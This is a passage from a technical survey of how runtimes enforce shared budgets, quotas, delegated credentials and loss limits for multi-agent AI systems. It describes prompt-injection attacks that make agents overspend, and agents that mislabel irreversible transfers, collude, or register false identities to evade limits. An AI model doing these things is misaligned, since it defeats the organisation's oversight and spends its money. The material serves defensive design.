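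| Has this record's version changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

None of these checks allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. When the program checked first and wrote in a separate step, and the change was forced to happen between the two, 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

A predicate check can catch only the dangers its declared conditions cover. In five further scenarios, the danger lay outside those conditions, and the check missed all five. A version check can catch an unforeseen change to the record itself, but not a change elsewhere. Version checks therefore make sense where nobody can list the conditions reliably and a needless retry does little harm.

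The runtime should also store the version number given to the model, rather than rely on the model to repeat it. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had been given. If the record has moved from version 17 to 18 and the model writes 18, the check passes even though the model was given outdated data.

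For a budget, the predicate check and the reservation can be the same database statement:

```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 60
WHERE settled + reserved + 60 <= spending_limit;
```

If the condition fails, the database changes nothing and the runtime refuses the order. A version check would be a poor choice here because every purchase changes the record, so the check would reject a $60 order after any other purchase, even with thousands of dollars left. If the order also counts against limits in other records, the runtime must put all the updates in one transaction so that either every reservation succeeds or none does.

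### Queues for rate limits

When a new request would exceed the cap on requests per minute, the runtime can queue it instead of refusing it. All agents that use the same API key need to share the queue, or they may send their requests at the same moment.

The runtime can't observe when the provider counts a request. If the provider counts requests over the past 60 seconds, the runtime can safely count each one from when it is sent until 60 seconds after the response arrives. The provider must have counted the request between sending and response, so the runtime never frees the place too early. A request that takes 8 seconds to answer occupies its place for 68 seconds instead of 60.

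A retry with the same identifier as the original request shouldn't cause a second payment, so it can use the money already reserved. But the provider may count it as another request toward its rate limit, so it needs a new place in the queue.

The facts behind a decision can also change while an order waits. If the runtime checks the budget when an order joins the queue, it should either reserve the money then or check again before sending the order.

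### One shared counter or several local copies

An organization with many gateways can have them all check one shared counter before allowing each call, but every call then has to wait for a reply. Alternatively, each gateway can check a local copy and exchange totals with the others every few seconds. This is faster, but the local copy may not include recent spending through other gateways.

The possible overspending has a simple limit if each gateway can approve only so much per second. With n gateways, at most v dollars per second through each, and copies that are never more than T seconds old, the total can reach at most:

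limit + (n − 1) × v × T

If four gateways can each spend up to $5 per second and rely on copies of the total that are up to two seconds old, they can exceed the budget by at most $30. That would be serious for a $100 budget but minor for a $10,000 one. The organization can prevent any overspending by setting the gateways' limit $30 below the budget.

For most agent payments, the strict counter seems clearly better. CapLease's procedure added less than a millisecond on average in its tests, and even a network round trip of 50 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to respond. Local copies make more sense for counting very frequent, cheap events, such as token use, where a small excess does little harm.

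The choice matters more when the connection fails. Pollard stops admitting calls, or reports uncertainty, when it can't reach its database. Gateways with local copies could continue, but as their copies aged, the possible excess would rise by $15 every second in the example above. To keep any limit, they would have to stop approving payments after a fixed time.

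## Dividing a shared limit among agents

A gateway that loses its connection to a shared counter can still approve payments safely if it already holds its own part of the budget. Suppose the total limit is B. The organization gives each agent i a quota B_i, and the quotas add up to B. If each agent's spending s_i stays within its quota, then:

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n ≤ B_1 + B_2 + … + B_n = B

Each gate then has a complete record of what counts against its quota, so a local check is enough. The gate still has to check and reserve in one step, because an agent can have several calls pending.

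### What fixed quotas waste

The price is flexibility, because one agent can't borrow another's unused share, as Heng notes. Suppose agent i wants to spend D_i on small purchases. A shared ledger allows total spending of min(D_1 + … + D_n, B), while quotas allow only:

min(D_1, B_1) + … + min(D_n, B_n)

The two amounts are equal if every agent stays within its quota or every agent uses up its quota. The gap is largest when one agent has all the demand. With equal quotas, that agent can spend only B/n.

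Quotas can block a lot of spending that the shared budget could cover, even if each quota equals its agent's average demand. Suppose four agents split a monthly budget of $100 into quotas of $25 each. Each month, each agent independently has a 50% chance of needing $50 worth of small items and otherwise needs nothing, so its average demand is $25. A shared ledger would allow average spending of $81.25 a month, but the quotas allow only $50, about 38% less.

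Large purchases make this worse. If two agents have $50 each, neither can buy a $60 keyboard, even if the other needs nothing all month.

Real agents can draw on a shared budget quite unevenly. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran four agents at once on a shared pool of $0.05 for model calls. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls and spent $0.04 in total. With equal quotas of $0.0125, the busiest agent would have had to stop after about seven calls if its calls cost about the average. This was only one run, but it shows how an equal split can stop one agent while others have money left.

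### Moving quota between agents

The agents can reduce this waste by transferring unused quota. To move $20 from the second agent to the first:

1. The second agent's gate checks that it has $20 neither spent nor reserved, and lowers its quota by $20 in the same atomic step.
2. It sends the first agent's gate a message with the amount and a unique identifier.
3. The first agent's gate raises its quota by $20, unless it has already processed a message with that identifier.

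If the message gets lost, nobody can use the $20 until the second gate sends it again, but the agents can't overspend. Raising the first agent's quota before lowering the second's would be unsafe, because both agents could spend the same $20 in between.

Another option is to keep part of the budget in a central pool. The office could give each of its four agents $10 and leave $60 in the pool. An agent that wants a $60 keyboard would request another $50 from the pool, while small purchases would need no communication. A larger pool wastes less of the budget but leads to more requests. Khan's pool is the extreme case because agents reserved money from it for every call.

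During a network failure, each agent can continue until its own quota runs out. The quota to give each agent in advance therefore depends mostly on how long the agent needs to work without access to the shared pool.

### A helper's allowance comes out of its parent's

Delegation can follow the same rule. If an agent with $100 gives a helper a $60 allowance, the agent keeps $40. If the helper spends $35 and returns the rest, the agent has $65. The helper can divide its own allowance among further helpers, and the whole group still can't spend more than the original $100. If allowances weren't subtracted from the giver's balance, every new helper would add to the total that the group could spend.

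In the Python library *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), each agent has a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, it gives the child part of its budget. If the parent has a limit on any of these resources, the child must have one too. Otherwise a parent with ten tool calls left could create a child with unlimited calls.

Version 0.0.3 mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 that gave a child −$50 would end up with 100 − (−50) = $150. Version 0.0.4 fixed this by requiring every amount to be finite and non-negative. It also fixed a bug that let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out.

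Concordat doesn't include prices for tools or models, so the application has to charge dollar amounts itself. The library stops a run once the balance reaches zero. If an application charges purchases only after they happen, an agent with $1 left could presumably still buy a $60 keyboard.

The library also controls the order of an agent's actions by offering the model only the tools allowed at the current step. A developer can extend an existing agent, but Concordat rejects any extension that could reach an outcome by a forbidden route, such as issuing a refund without the required human approval.

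Sikaroudi tested these ordering rules, not the budget splitting. In simulated airline conversations, customers pressured the agent to change a booking without first giving an explicit "yes". A standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. An agent using Concordat made none, but this was guaranteed because the library and the test used the same definition of a "yes". Task success did not differ significantly.

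### Making double spending a compile error

A programmer might forget to subtract the allowance, or keep using the old budget afterwards. Khan's library, also called token-budgets, uses the programming language Rust to prevent these mistakes. In Rust, every value has one owner. Passing a value to another part of the program can transfer ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of it by the original owner. A value that a program can use at most once is called affine.

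In simplified form, a split looks like this:

```
let (for_helper, rest) = budget.split(60, 40);
start_helper(for_helper);
budget.spend(60);     // does not compile
```

The split uses up the original budget and produces two new ones that add up to it. The last line spends from a budget that the program has already given away, so the program won't compile. The compiler also rejects attempts to copy a budget. Spending also uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one.

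Khan chose affine values over linear ones, which a program must use exactly once. With affine values, a helper that stops early can discard its remaining allowance, which can waste money but can't break the limit.

### The race experiment

Khan tested three agents acting at once on a shared budget. Each agent made one model call that cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the careful versions reserved 31 thousandths of a cent per call to be safe.

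The careless version used asyncio, Python's standard tool for running tasks concurrently. Each helper checked the budget, waited for the model's response and then recorded the cost. While the first helper waited, the other two checked the same unspent budget, so all three went ahead and spent 69 units. Khan ran each version 30 times:

| Version | Limit | Runs over the limit | Helpers allowed to run |
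|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 |
| Python, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 |

All three careful designs kept to the limit. The advantage of affine budgets is that a programmer can't write the careless version by accident, whereas a lock is safe only if the programmer remembers to use it. When Khan translated the careless version into Rust in three different ways, the compiler rejected all of them.

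The experiment also shows that fixed quotas waste budget. With a limit of 60, each helper received 20 units, less than one call uses, so none could do anything. The shared budget had room for one helper, and would have had room for two if the reservations had matched the 23 units actually used.

Khan set the models to respond as predictably as possible, so the runs were nearly identical. The result shows how the error happens, but 30 out of 30 does not estimate how often it happens in practice. Khan did find 11 public reports of overspending related to delegation.

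For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as the Rust library. The compiler's guarantee covers only one running program, so if a helper runs on another machine, the two machines need a shared service or a transfer procedure like the one above. The library restricts which parts of the program can create a budget from nothing, because code that can do this can bypass the limit.

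### Credentials that can only become narrower

Agents also delegate permissions, usually by passing on a token. This can expose unrelated data. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), a user's ordinary login token may cover both project files and personnel records, so an agent that receives it to work on a project can also read the personnel records. According to *CAPMAS*, the standard solution is to get a narrower token from the login server, but this takes a network request for each step of delegation. *AIP* (2026) notes that the new token also carries no record of the earlier steps.

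A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a signature. Nobody can work out the key from the signature. The office could issue a payment token and its agent could then add two restrictions:

```
sig0 = HMAC(office secret, "rid=123")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "recipient = Keyboard Co")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "amount <= 60")
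```

Each signature is the key for the next, so anyone who holds the token can add a restriction. The agent gives its helper the restrictions and sig2, but not the earlier signatures. To remove the $60 cap, the helper would need sig1, which it can't calculate from sig2. The payment service has the office's secret, so it can recalculate the chain and check that the signature matches the restrictions.

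This is fast, but every service that checks tokens needs the secret or must ask one that has it. Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check them without being able to issue its own, and they can carry rules in a small logic language, as *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes. *CAPMAS* rejects Biscuit for use in frequent messages between agents because its tokens are larger and take more computation.

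Several proposals for agents build on macaroons. *AIP* mentions Google DeepMind's Delegation Capability Tokens. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes keeping the full chain of delegation available to the runtime, so a rule can depend on who delegated to whom. It also gives each permission its own expiry time.

Narrowing a token doesn't limit total use, as in the earlier example of ten helpers with $100 credentials. A service can limit the total by charging every token derived from the original to one ledger entry. Macaroons make this easy because all these tokens contain the same identifier (here 123).

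### Resources that agents acquire during a task

An agent can also gain permissions by buying or creating something. A cloud provider may give it a new computer together with a credential, for example, or it may register an account or start another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that checking the purchase isn't enough and give three examples:

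- An agent may spend $20 on a read-only computer. It pays the right price and receives a valid receipt, but the computer comes with an administrator credential.
- An agent may have permission to run one helper. It signs up for a free service under four names and gets four helpers without spending anything.
- An agent may buy a credential and get a refund, but the credential still works.

All three cases would pass a budget check. Zhu and Wang prove that no check limited to transaction records can decide safely when the same record could belong to a harmless or a dangerous resource.

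Their runtime therefore quarantines every new resource. The agent proposes an acquisition, and the runtime reserves the budget for it and sends the request. When the resource arrives, the runtime stores it where the agent can't use it and queries the provider for the resource's actual capabilities. It decides whether to activate the resource only after this check. The agent receives a handle to use through the runtime instead of the credential, and the runtime checks each later use.

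The decision accounts for everything the task already holds. For example, a task may be allowed a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing online, but not both. Separate checks would approve both credentials, much as separate budget checks would approve two $60 keyboards that together exceed the limit.

Zhu and Wang prove eight properties:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quarantine non-authority | The agent can't act through a resource in quarantine |
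| Backed activation | Every active resource traces back to authority the task already had |
| Non-amplification | New resources never take the task beyond its overall limits |
| Split non-evasion | Dividing an acquisition into smaller ones doesn't avoid the limits |
| At-most-once activation | A crash or retry can't activate the same acquisition twice |
| Refund non-resurrection | A refund returns money but doesn't restore authority |
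| Epoch non-inheritance | Authority granted under old rules or identity records doesn't carry over to new ones |
| Effect confinement | The agent's use of the resource also stays within the limits |

The proofs rest on three demanding assumptions: every acquisition and use goes through the runtime, the provider reports honestly what a resource can do, and the runtime can detect when several names belong to the same agent. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of documentation from five sources and found that none alone supplied all the information required for activation.

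In tests with five kinds of resource, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. An independent checker detected all 89 records that the researchers had tampered with. In another test, agents' calls led to requests to start Docker containers, which run programs in isolation. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorized container. The researchers scripted these cases, so they show that the implementation follows the design but not how it would handle unfamiliar providers.

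### Why local rules exclude safe combinations

Shield researchers have examined the same tradeoff more generally. A central shield uses a model of the whole system to decide which combinations of actions leave a safe way to continue. Local shields give each agent its own list of permitted actions, so agents don't have to communicate before acting.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two agents that each have two possible actions. The two-keyboard example has the same structure. With $100 left, each agent can either order a $60 keyboard or wait:

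| | Second agent waits | Second agent orders |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent waits** | $0, safe | $60, safe |
| **First agent orders** | $60, safe | $120, unsafe |

A central shield can allow all three safe combinations. Suppose instead that each local shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Ordering is unsafe if the other agent also orders, so both shields forbid it, and the office can't buy a keyboard.

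The local shields could instead let only the first agent order. This allows two of the three safe combinations, the most that local rules can safely allow here. Local rules allow every combination of the actions they permit separately, so if each agent may either order or wait, both may order. The permitted combinations therefore always form a rectangle in the table, but the three safe combinations don't.

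Quotas have the same limitation. If two agents can safely spend any amounts that add up to at most B, equal quotas allow half of the safe combinations, and no other fixed quotas allow more. For n agents, fixed quotas can allow at most n!/nⁿ of the safe combinations, which is about 22% for three agents and under 4% for five. The practical loss is usually smaller because agents rarely need most of the safe combinations.

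### Turning one shield into several

Adalat and colleagues describe a method by Melcer and colleagues for deriving local shields from a central one. It starts with one safe combination of actions for each situation, such as both agents waiting. It then adds actions to each agent's list of allowed actions, one at a time, as long as every resulting combination is safe. In the keyboard example, it could add "order" to the first agent's list, but it would then have to reject "order" for the second. Each agent must also be able to determine the shield's state from its own observations, because the state determines which list applies.

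This method starts from a central shield, and computing one takes far more computation as the number of agents grows. If each agent can be in 100 states, two agents have 10,000 combined states and five have 10 billion. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that computing a central shield for more than two agents was infeasible on its grid maps. The paper also tests factored shields, each covering part of the map. These prevented all collisions, and the agents usually performed about as well as they did with a central shield or no shield.

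### Letting agents rely on each other's promises

Assume–guarantee reasoning removes the need to compute a central shield. Each agent's shield guarantees one property and may assume that the other agents' shields guarantee theirs. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with a line of ten cars. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. The cars must not collide or fall too far behind the car ahead.

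Only the last car in line can have a shield that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Any other car might be hit from behind and brought to a halt, and it could then no longer control that distance.

The solution is to start with the last car. It has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't hit the car ahead. The next car's shield can then assume this and make the same guarantee about the car in front of it, and so on up the line. The cars don't need to communicate while driving. Brorholt and colleagues report that their approach cut the time to compute shields from hours to seconds.

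This works only if the dependencies have no loops. If two agents' guarantees depend on each other, proving them one at a time would be circular. Adalat and colleagues solve this by checking the whole set of guarantees, which they call a contract, at once. They build a model that tracks the environment and every guarantee, then look for permissions under which no combination of permitted actions can break any guarantee. The guarantees together must also imply the overall safety rule.

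In the keyboard example, one contract could require the second agent always to wait, so that the first can order. Another could reverse the roles. A learning algorithm chooses among the approved contracts based on how well the team performs under each. Every approved contract is safe, so a poor choice can reduce performance but can't cause a violation.

Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can recover the best safe deterministic behavior if the library of contracts can represent it. They tested it in six simulated environments with 15 algorithmic variants. As with any shield, the guarantees depend on having an accurate model, and that is realistic for a budget but probably not for open-ended work.

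## Charging for calls whose cost or harm is uncertain

The office's runtime could reserve exactly $60 for a keyboard because the vendor had published the price. The price of many other calls isn't known in advance. For example, language model providers bill by the token, and the number of tokens a model will write isn't known until it finishes. Other calls have a clear price but could do far more harm than the price reflects. To apply a shared limit to both kinds, the runtime needs a number to charge before each call runs.

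### Stopping the next call

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a team whose two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes a monitor that totals each agent's usage after every action and halts the agent at its limit.

The monitor learns a call's token use only when the call returns, so it can't prevent one expensive call from exceeding the limit, only block the calls after it. Ye and Tan therefore classify limits on the number of rounds or outside calls as fully enforceable, and a cost ceiling as only approximately enforceable.

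In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. They suggest holding back 10–15% of a team's budget for surprises. This team had 100,000 tokens, so even a 15% reserve would have fallen 1,000 tokens short of covering the overrun. They also report no violations of their conservation rule in 50 trials, but that rule only requires the agents' allowances to add up to no more than the team's budget, not that each agent stay within its allowance.

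Stopping an agent late still helps against loops. On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan compared pairs of agents that could revise their code up to six times with pairs that had three rounds, a limit of 50,000 tokens and regular updates on what was left. Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a drop that is not statistically significant but could be real. The average restricted run used 7% of its token limit, so the limit on rounds and the updates probably produced most of the reduction in token use.

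### Reserving the most a call can cost

To prevent the overrun itself, the runtime can limit the length of the answer in advance. *BOSS* (2026), a method for spending a fixed token budget on reasoning problems, makes a call only if:

tokens used so far + tokens in the prompt + cap on new tokens ≤ budget

For a budget in dollars, the runtime multiplies the prompt length and the output cap by their per-token prices. Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000 output tokens, the runtime reserves 3 + 6 = 9 cents. If the model answers in 500 tokens, the call costs 3.75 cents and the runtime releases the remaining 5.25 cents.

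Even the prompt's cost is hard to predict exactly, because the provider counts tokens in its own way and may add text, such as expanded tool descriptions. Khan's budget library estimates the token count from the number of bytes in the request. It doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models, because the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on complicated tool descriptions.

Khan proves that total spending stays within the budget under five assumptions:

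- The estimate of input tokens is never lower than the number the provider bills.
- The provider never bills more output tokens than the cap.
- The cost recorded after each call is at least what the provider charges.
- Prices don't change during the session.
- The budget is small enough for the program's integers to hold.

If each call costs at most what the runtime reserved for it, total spending stays within the budget, because the runtime never reserves more than the budget. Affine ownership of the budget only ensures that the program can't reserve the same money twice.

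Khan compared this method with five common arrangements on a task where the agent kept retrying. Three limited the number of steps, and two tracked cost but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the spending limit in all 30 runs, and Khan's library never did. The 30 runs were again nearly identical, but a further 160 runs with more varied model output also stayed within the limit. Step limits count calls rather than dollars, and in a related test one of them let spending reach about 14 times the limit.

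### What caution ties up

Reserving the worst case means reserving too much most of the time. Khan measured three ways of estimating the cost:

| Estimate | Amount reserved, as a multiple of the actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a fixed margin | Median 2.5, mean 6.2 | Negligible |
| Adaptive byte count | Median 2.1 | Negligible |
| Count from the provider's tokenizer | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

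Even with an exact count of the prompt, the reservation is close to the true cost only if answers come close to their length cap.

The runtime returns the unused part of each reservation after the call, but some of the budget becomes unusable near the end. In one run, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a limit of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks and the runtime refused the other 18, with 4.04 cents spent. Each call had cost about 0.18 cents, but the runtime reserved roughly one cent per call, so the remaining 0.96 cents was too little for another.

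Reserving too much hurts agents more when they work at the same time. If the runtime reserves six times the actual cost, a budget that could pay for 60 simultaneous calls covers only ten. Khan also calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each would reserve about $3,000 to spend $500. The excess is an expense on a prepaid account but harmless on one billed afterwards.

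The cost of a whole task is even less certain, because every call rereads the growing context. *TokenCast* forecasts this total and revises the forecast as the task proceeds. In a replay of recorded runs, it used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while completing the same share of runs. The forecast is useful for deciding which tasks to continue, but it can be too low, so a hard limit still needs a worst-case reservation for each call.

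### Costs outside the estimate

Reasoning models generate hidden tokens before they answer, and providers charge for them. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and notes that the output cap doesn't limit them, which violates the second assumption of the proof. In the example above, 20,000 hidden tokens would add 30 cents to a call for which the runtime had reserved 9 cents.

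Khan recommends using providers' own limits on thinking tokens as the main control. A limit of 1,024 thinking tokens would add about 1.5 cents to the reservation at the same price. The runtime then has to reserve money for thinking tokens the model may not use, and Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such work. If a provider's output cap includes the hidden tokens, the original bound applies.

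Releasing the unused part of a reservation creates another weakness, because the runtime relies on the provider to report what the call used. Khan cites four issues in Pydantic AI, an agent framework, where that report was missing or wrong. If the user cancels an answer halfway, the final report may never arrive.

Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each level of reporting error, using costs from real calls. When the provider reported half of the true use, 666 sessions exceeded the limit. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138% of the limit. Comparing the ledger with the actual bill after every three calls cut the average excess to 23%. The runtime could also avoid depending on usage reports by never releasing the unused part of a reservation, as in the strict procedure for payment cards, but with a six-fold reservation this would waste about five-sixths of the budget.

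### Sixty-three reported overruns

Khan also searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and confirmed 63 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which users had overspent. In the most expensive one, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code's procedure for shortening long conversations. A further 47 entries contain no confirmed overrun and are mostly requests for a budget feature or developers' admissions that theirs was missing or broken.

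Of the 110 entries, 27 mainly involve retry loops, 22 involve costs that the operator couldn't track properly, and 11 involve delegation to several helpers. Races between simultaneous agents are therefore a minority of the entries, and a correct running total for a single agent would have limited much of the damage.

These counts don't show how common overspending is. Khan chose projects partly because they had a budget setting or a complaint about runaway costs, and then searched for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop". The sample also leaves out closed products, small projects and trackers in other languages. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects without filtering for such complaints and found possible cases in 12, but only one person classified them.

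The counts by cause are also uncertain, because two people agreed only moderately on the cause of each entry (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed well on whether an entry was a bug or a feature request (0.84).

### Attackers who run up the bill

An attacker who controls a web page or a tool's output can make an agent overspend. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways to do this: planting text that stays in the agent's context and is charged for again at every call, returning an enormous tool result, and sending false error messages that provoke retries. The agent may still finish its task, so the overspending can go unnoticed until the bill arrives.

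The BA-Agent system fixes a graph of subtasks before the agent starts and gives each subtask a single grant of tokens. The agent never gets another grant for retrying, replanning or renaming a subtask. A trusted program confirms each result in the business's own records before the next subtask can start, so a tool can't unlock more tokens by returning the word "completed".

The grant has to cover the subtask's peak need, which is larger than what it spends. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that each use 2,000 tokens but could each have used 10,000. It spends 6,000 in total, but before the third call it has spent 4,000 and must reserve 10,000, so it needs a grant of 14,000. BA-Agent measures these peaks in harmless training runs, takes a high quantile and corrects it for how far the estimate missed on tasks left out of the fitting. It then takes the larger of this figure and the most the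 subtask's first request could use, and adds 2%.

BA-Agent freezes a subtask if it runs out of tokens or triggers a loop detector. BA-Agent may then resume the work from trusted records, using tokens from a recovery pool. The pool holds 10% of the run's total, never refills, and allows at most three attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks against an agent with the same graph of subtasks but no token budget. Without an attack, a Qwen agent completed 76% of tasks either way, and a DeepSeek agent went from 83% to 86%. Token use changed by less than 2%. The strongest version of each attack had these effects on the Qwen agent:

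| Attack | Average tokens, without → with BA-Agent | Tasks completed, without → with BA-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the context | 274,700 → 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| Enormous tool result | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| False errors | 218,300 → 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The defense is very effective against a single enormous result but does little against false errors. Against text that stays in the context, it cut token use by 23%, but task completion fell by 14 percentage points, so an attacker who wants to disrupt the work may still succeed. Under the three attacks, BA-Agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and only 21% to 31% without it.

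The experiment doesn't show that grants for each subtask work better than a single cap on the whole task, because the other agent had no token budget. BA-Agent also limits the size of tool results, and this limit alone could explain much of the saving when a tool returned the enormous result.

### Charging for possible loss

The tokens a call uses eventually appear on a bill, but the harm it might cause may not, even though an organization may want to limit that harm just as strictly. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. When a supplier's prices jump, it makes sense for every agent to buy at once. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together the orders commit the company to far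 more than it would accept.

The purchase price is a poor measure of this exposure. A draft order that the company can cancel may cost it nothing, while a long-term contract may be impossible to escape. Mohammadi instead charges each action for its residual loss, meaning what the company would still lose after refunds, cancellations and other recovery. This loss is uncertain, so the charge is a quantile:

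c_γ(e) = the amount that the residual loss from action e stays within, with probability γ

In Mohammadi's simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average, so the average loss on a $15,000 order is $3,750. The charge is $7,800 because γ is 95% and the corresponding loss is 52% of the price. This method assigns each action a cautious loss figure and adds these figures as though they were certain, whereas a chance constraint limits the probability that the total is too high.

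The runtime keeps separate ledgers for the agent, its workflow and the tenant, which is the organization that owns the workflow. It approves an action only if the charge fits within what remains in all three ledgers, and it reserves the charge in all of them in one atomic step. If the agent has $20,000 left, the workflow $60,000 and the tenant $5,000, the runtime refuses a $15,000 order.

An agent could cheat by describing a nonrefundable transfer as refundable, so the runtime assigns each action's type itself, using a trusted registry. The registry identifies the type from the tool's identity and signed specification, the address and form of the request, and later the receipt. If several types could match, the runtime applies the highest charge among them. Splitting an order doesn't help the agent, because ten orders of $5,000 carry the same total charge as one of $50,000.

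The ledger can guarantee only that the charges stay within the budget. Whether the actual losses do depends on how good the charges are.

### Fifty simulated purchasing agents

Mohammadi tested the design in a simulation with fifty agents and 1,000 time steps. For 50 of those steps, a price alarm made each agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase. On average, the agents would propose about 24 purchases outside the alarm and 125 during it, with a median price of about $15,000. One version checked only the size and rate of each agent's orders. The other added the shared budget, set equal to the $250,000 tolerance.

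With separate checks, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, they exceeded it in none. Mohammadi then kept the tolerance fixed and changed the number of agents:

| Agents | Average loss with separate checks | With the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 |
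| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 |

The 48-fold figure arises mostly because twenty times as many agents make twenty times as many purchases against the same limit. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate more than $250,000. The figure illustrates what can happen if nobody adds up the orders, but it is not a forecast for a real company.

The 0.48 also follows from the settings. A full budget allows about $481,000 of purchases ($250,000 / 0.52), and a quarter of that is $120,000, so losing it would use 48% of the tolerance. The budget is therefore quite cautious when losses are independent.

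The simulation can't show whether a real company could set such charges, because Mohammadi drew the losses from the same distribution that determined the charges. A real company would have to estimate its losses from past cases, and some harms, such as a leaked customer list, have no natural price. The simulation also left out refunds, which would have freed some of the budget. In a separate speed test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds, but the ledger was in one machine's memory and would have been lost in a crash.

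The comparison with simpler controls is more informative, since they faced the same simulated losses:

- **An emergency stop** that halted all agents once losses reached the tolerance ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant information, and at 2.2 times with information 50 steps old. By the time a loss is visible, other purchases have already gone through.
- **A cap on the total purchase price** was safe but wasteful. When some actions were refundable and others final, charging by type allowed 1.8 times as much value to go through. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

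In another test, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. Separate checks let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped it at $459,000.

### When the charges are wrong

Overcharging is easy to notice because the runtime refuses work and somebody complains. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Nobody complains about charges that are too low until the losses arrive, and at half the correct charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Mohammadi concludes that uncertain charges should err on the high side.

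Wrong labels did more damage. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry exists to prevent this, so the company has to trust both the people who maintain it and those who write the tool specifications.

The most difficult failure can occur even when every label is correct. If many agents buy the same product during a panic, the company may have trouble reselling any of it. Mohammadi simulated this by lowering the average recovery during the alarm from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger still showed everything within the limit.

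This follows from a rough calculation. When the budget is used up, the company has bought goods for $481,000. It loses 25% of the value of purchases made in normal times and 75% of the value of those made during the alarm. Its total loss passes $250,000 once about 54% of the purchases, by value, are made during the alarm.

The runtime could raise its charges when it detects such an event, but it has to detect it quickly. In a 50-step alarm, detection after five steps still left 39% of runs over the limit. Detection after ten steps was no better than no detection, presumably because most of the budget had been spent by then.

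There is good evidence that agents act alike. Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that when agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. These records show that agents' actions coincide, but not whether recovery gets harder for all of them at once.

Adding up quantiles can understate the combined risk even when losses are independent. Suppose each of two contracts has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The 95% quantile for each is zero, so both charges are zero. But there is a 7.8% chance that at least one contract fails, so the 95% quantile for the pair is $100,000. Mohammadi mentions expected shortfall as an alternative. This is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and adding it up across contracts never understates the expected shortfall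 of the combination. Here it would charge $80,000 for each contract, or $160,000 in total, while the expected shortfall for the pair is about $103,000. Calculating it still requires knowing how likely the rare loss is.

### The price in useful work

When the budget equaled the tolerance, all ordinary purchases before the alarm went through, but only 14% of purchases during the alarm did. Some of the refused purchases would have been sensible, since the price really had jumped. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of the ordinary purchases. Doubling the original budget allowed more purchases during the alarm, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

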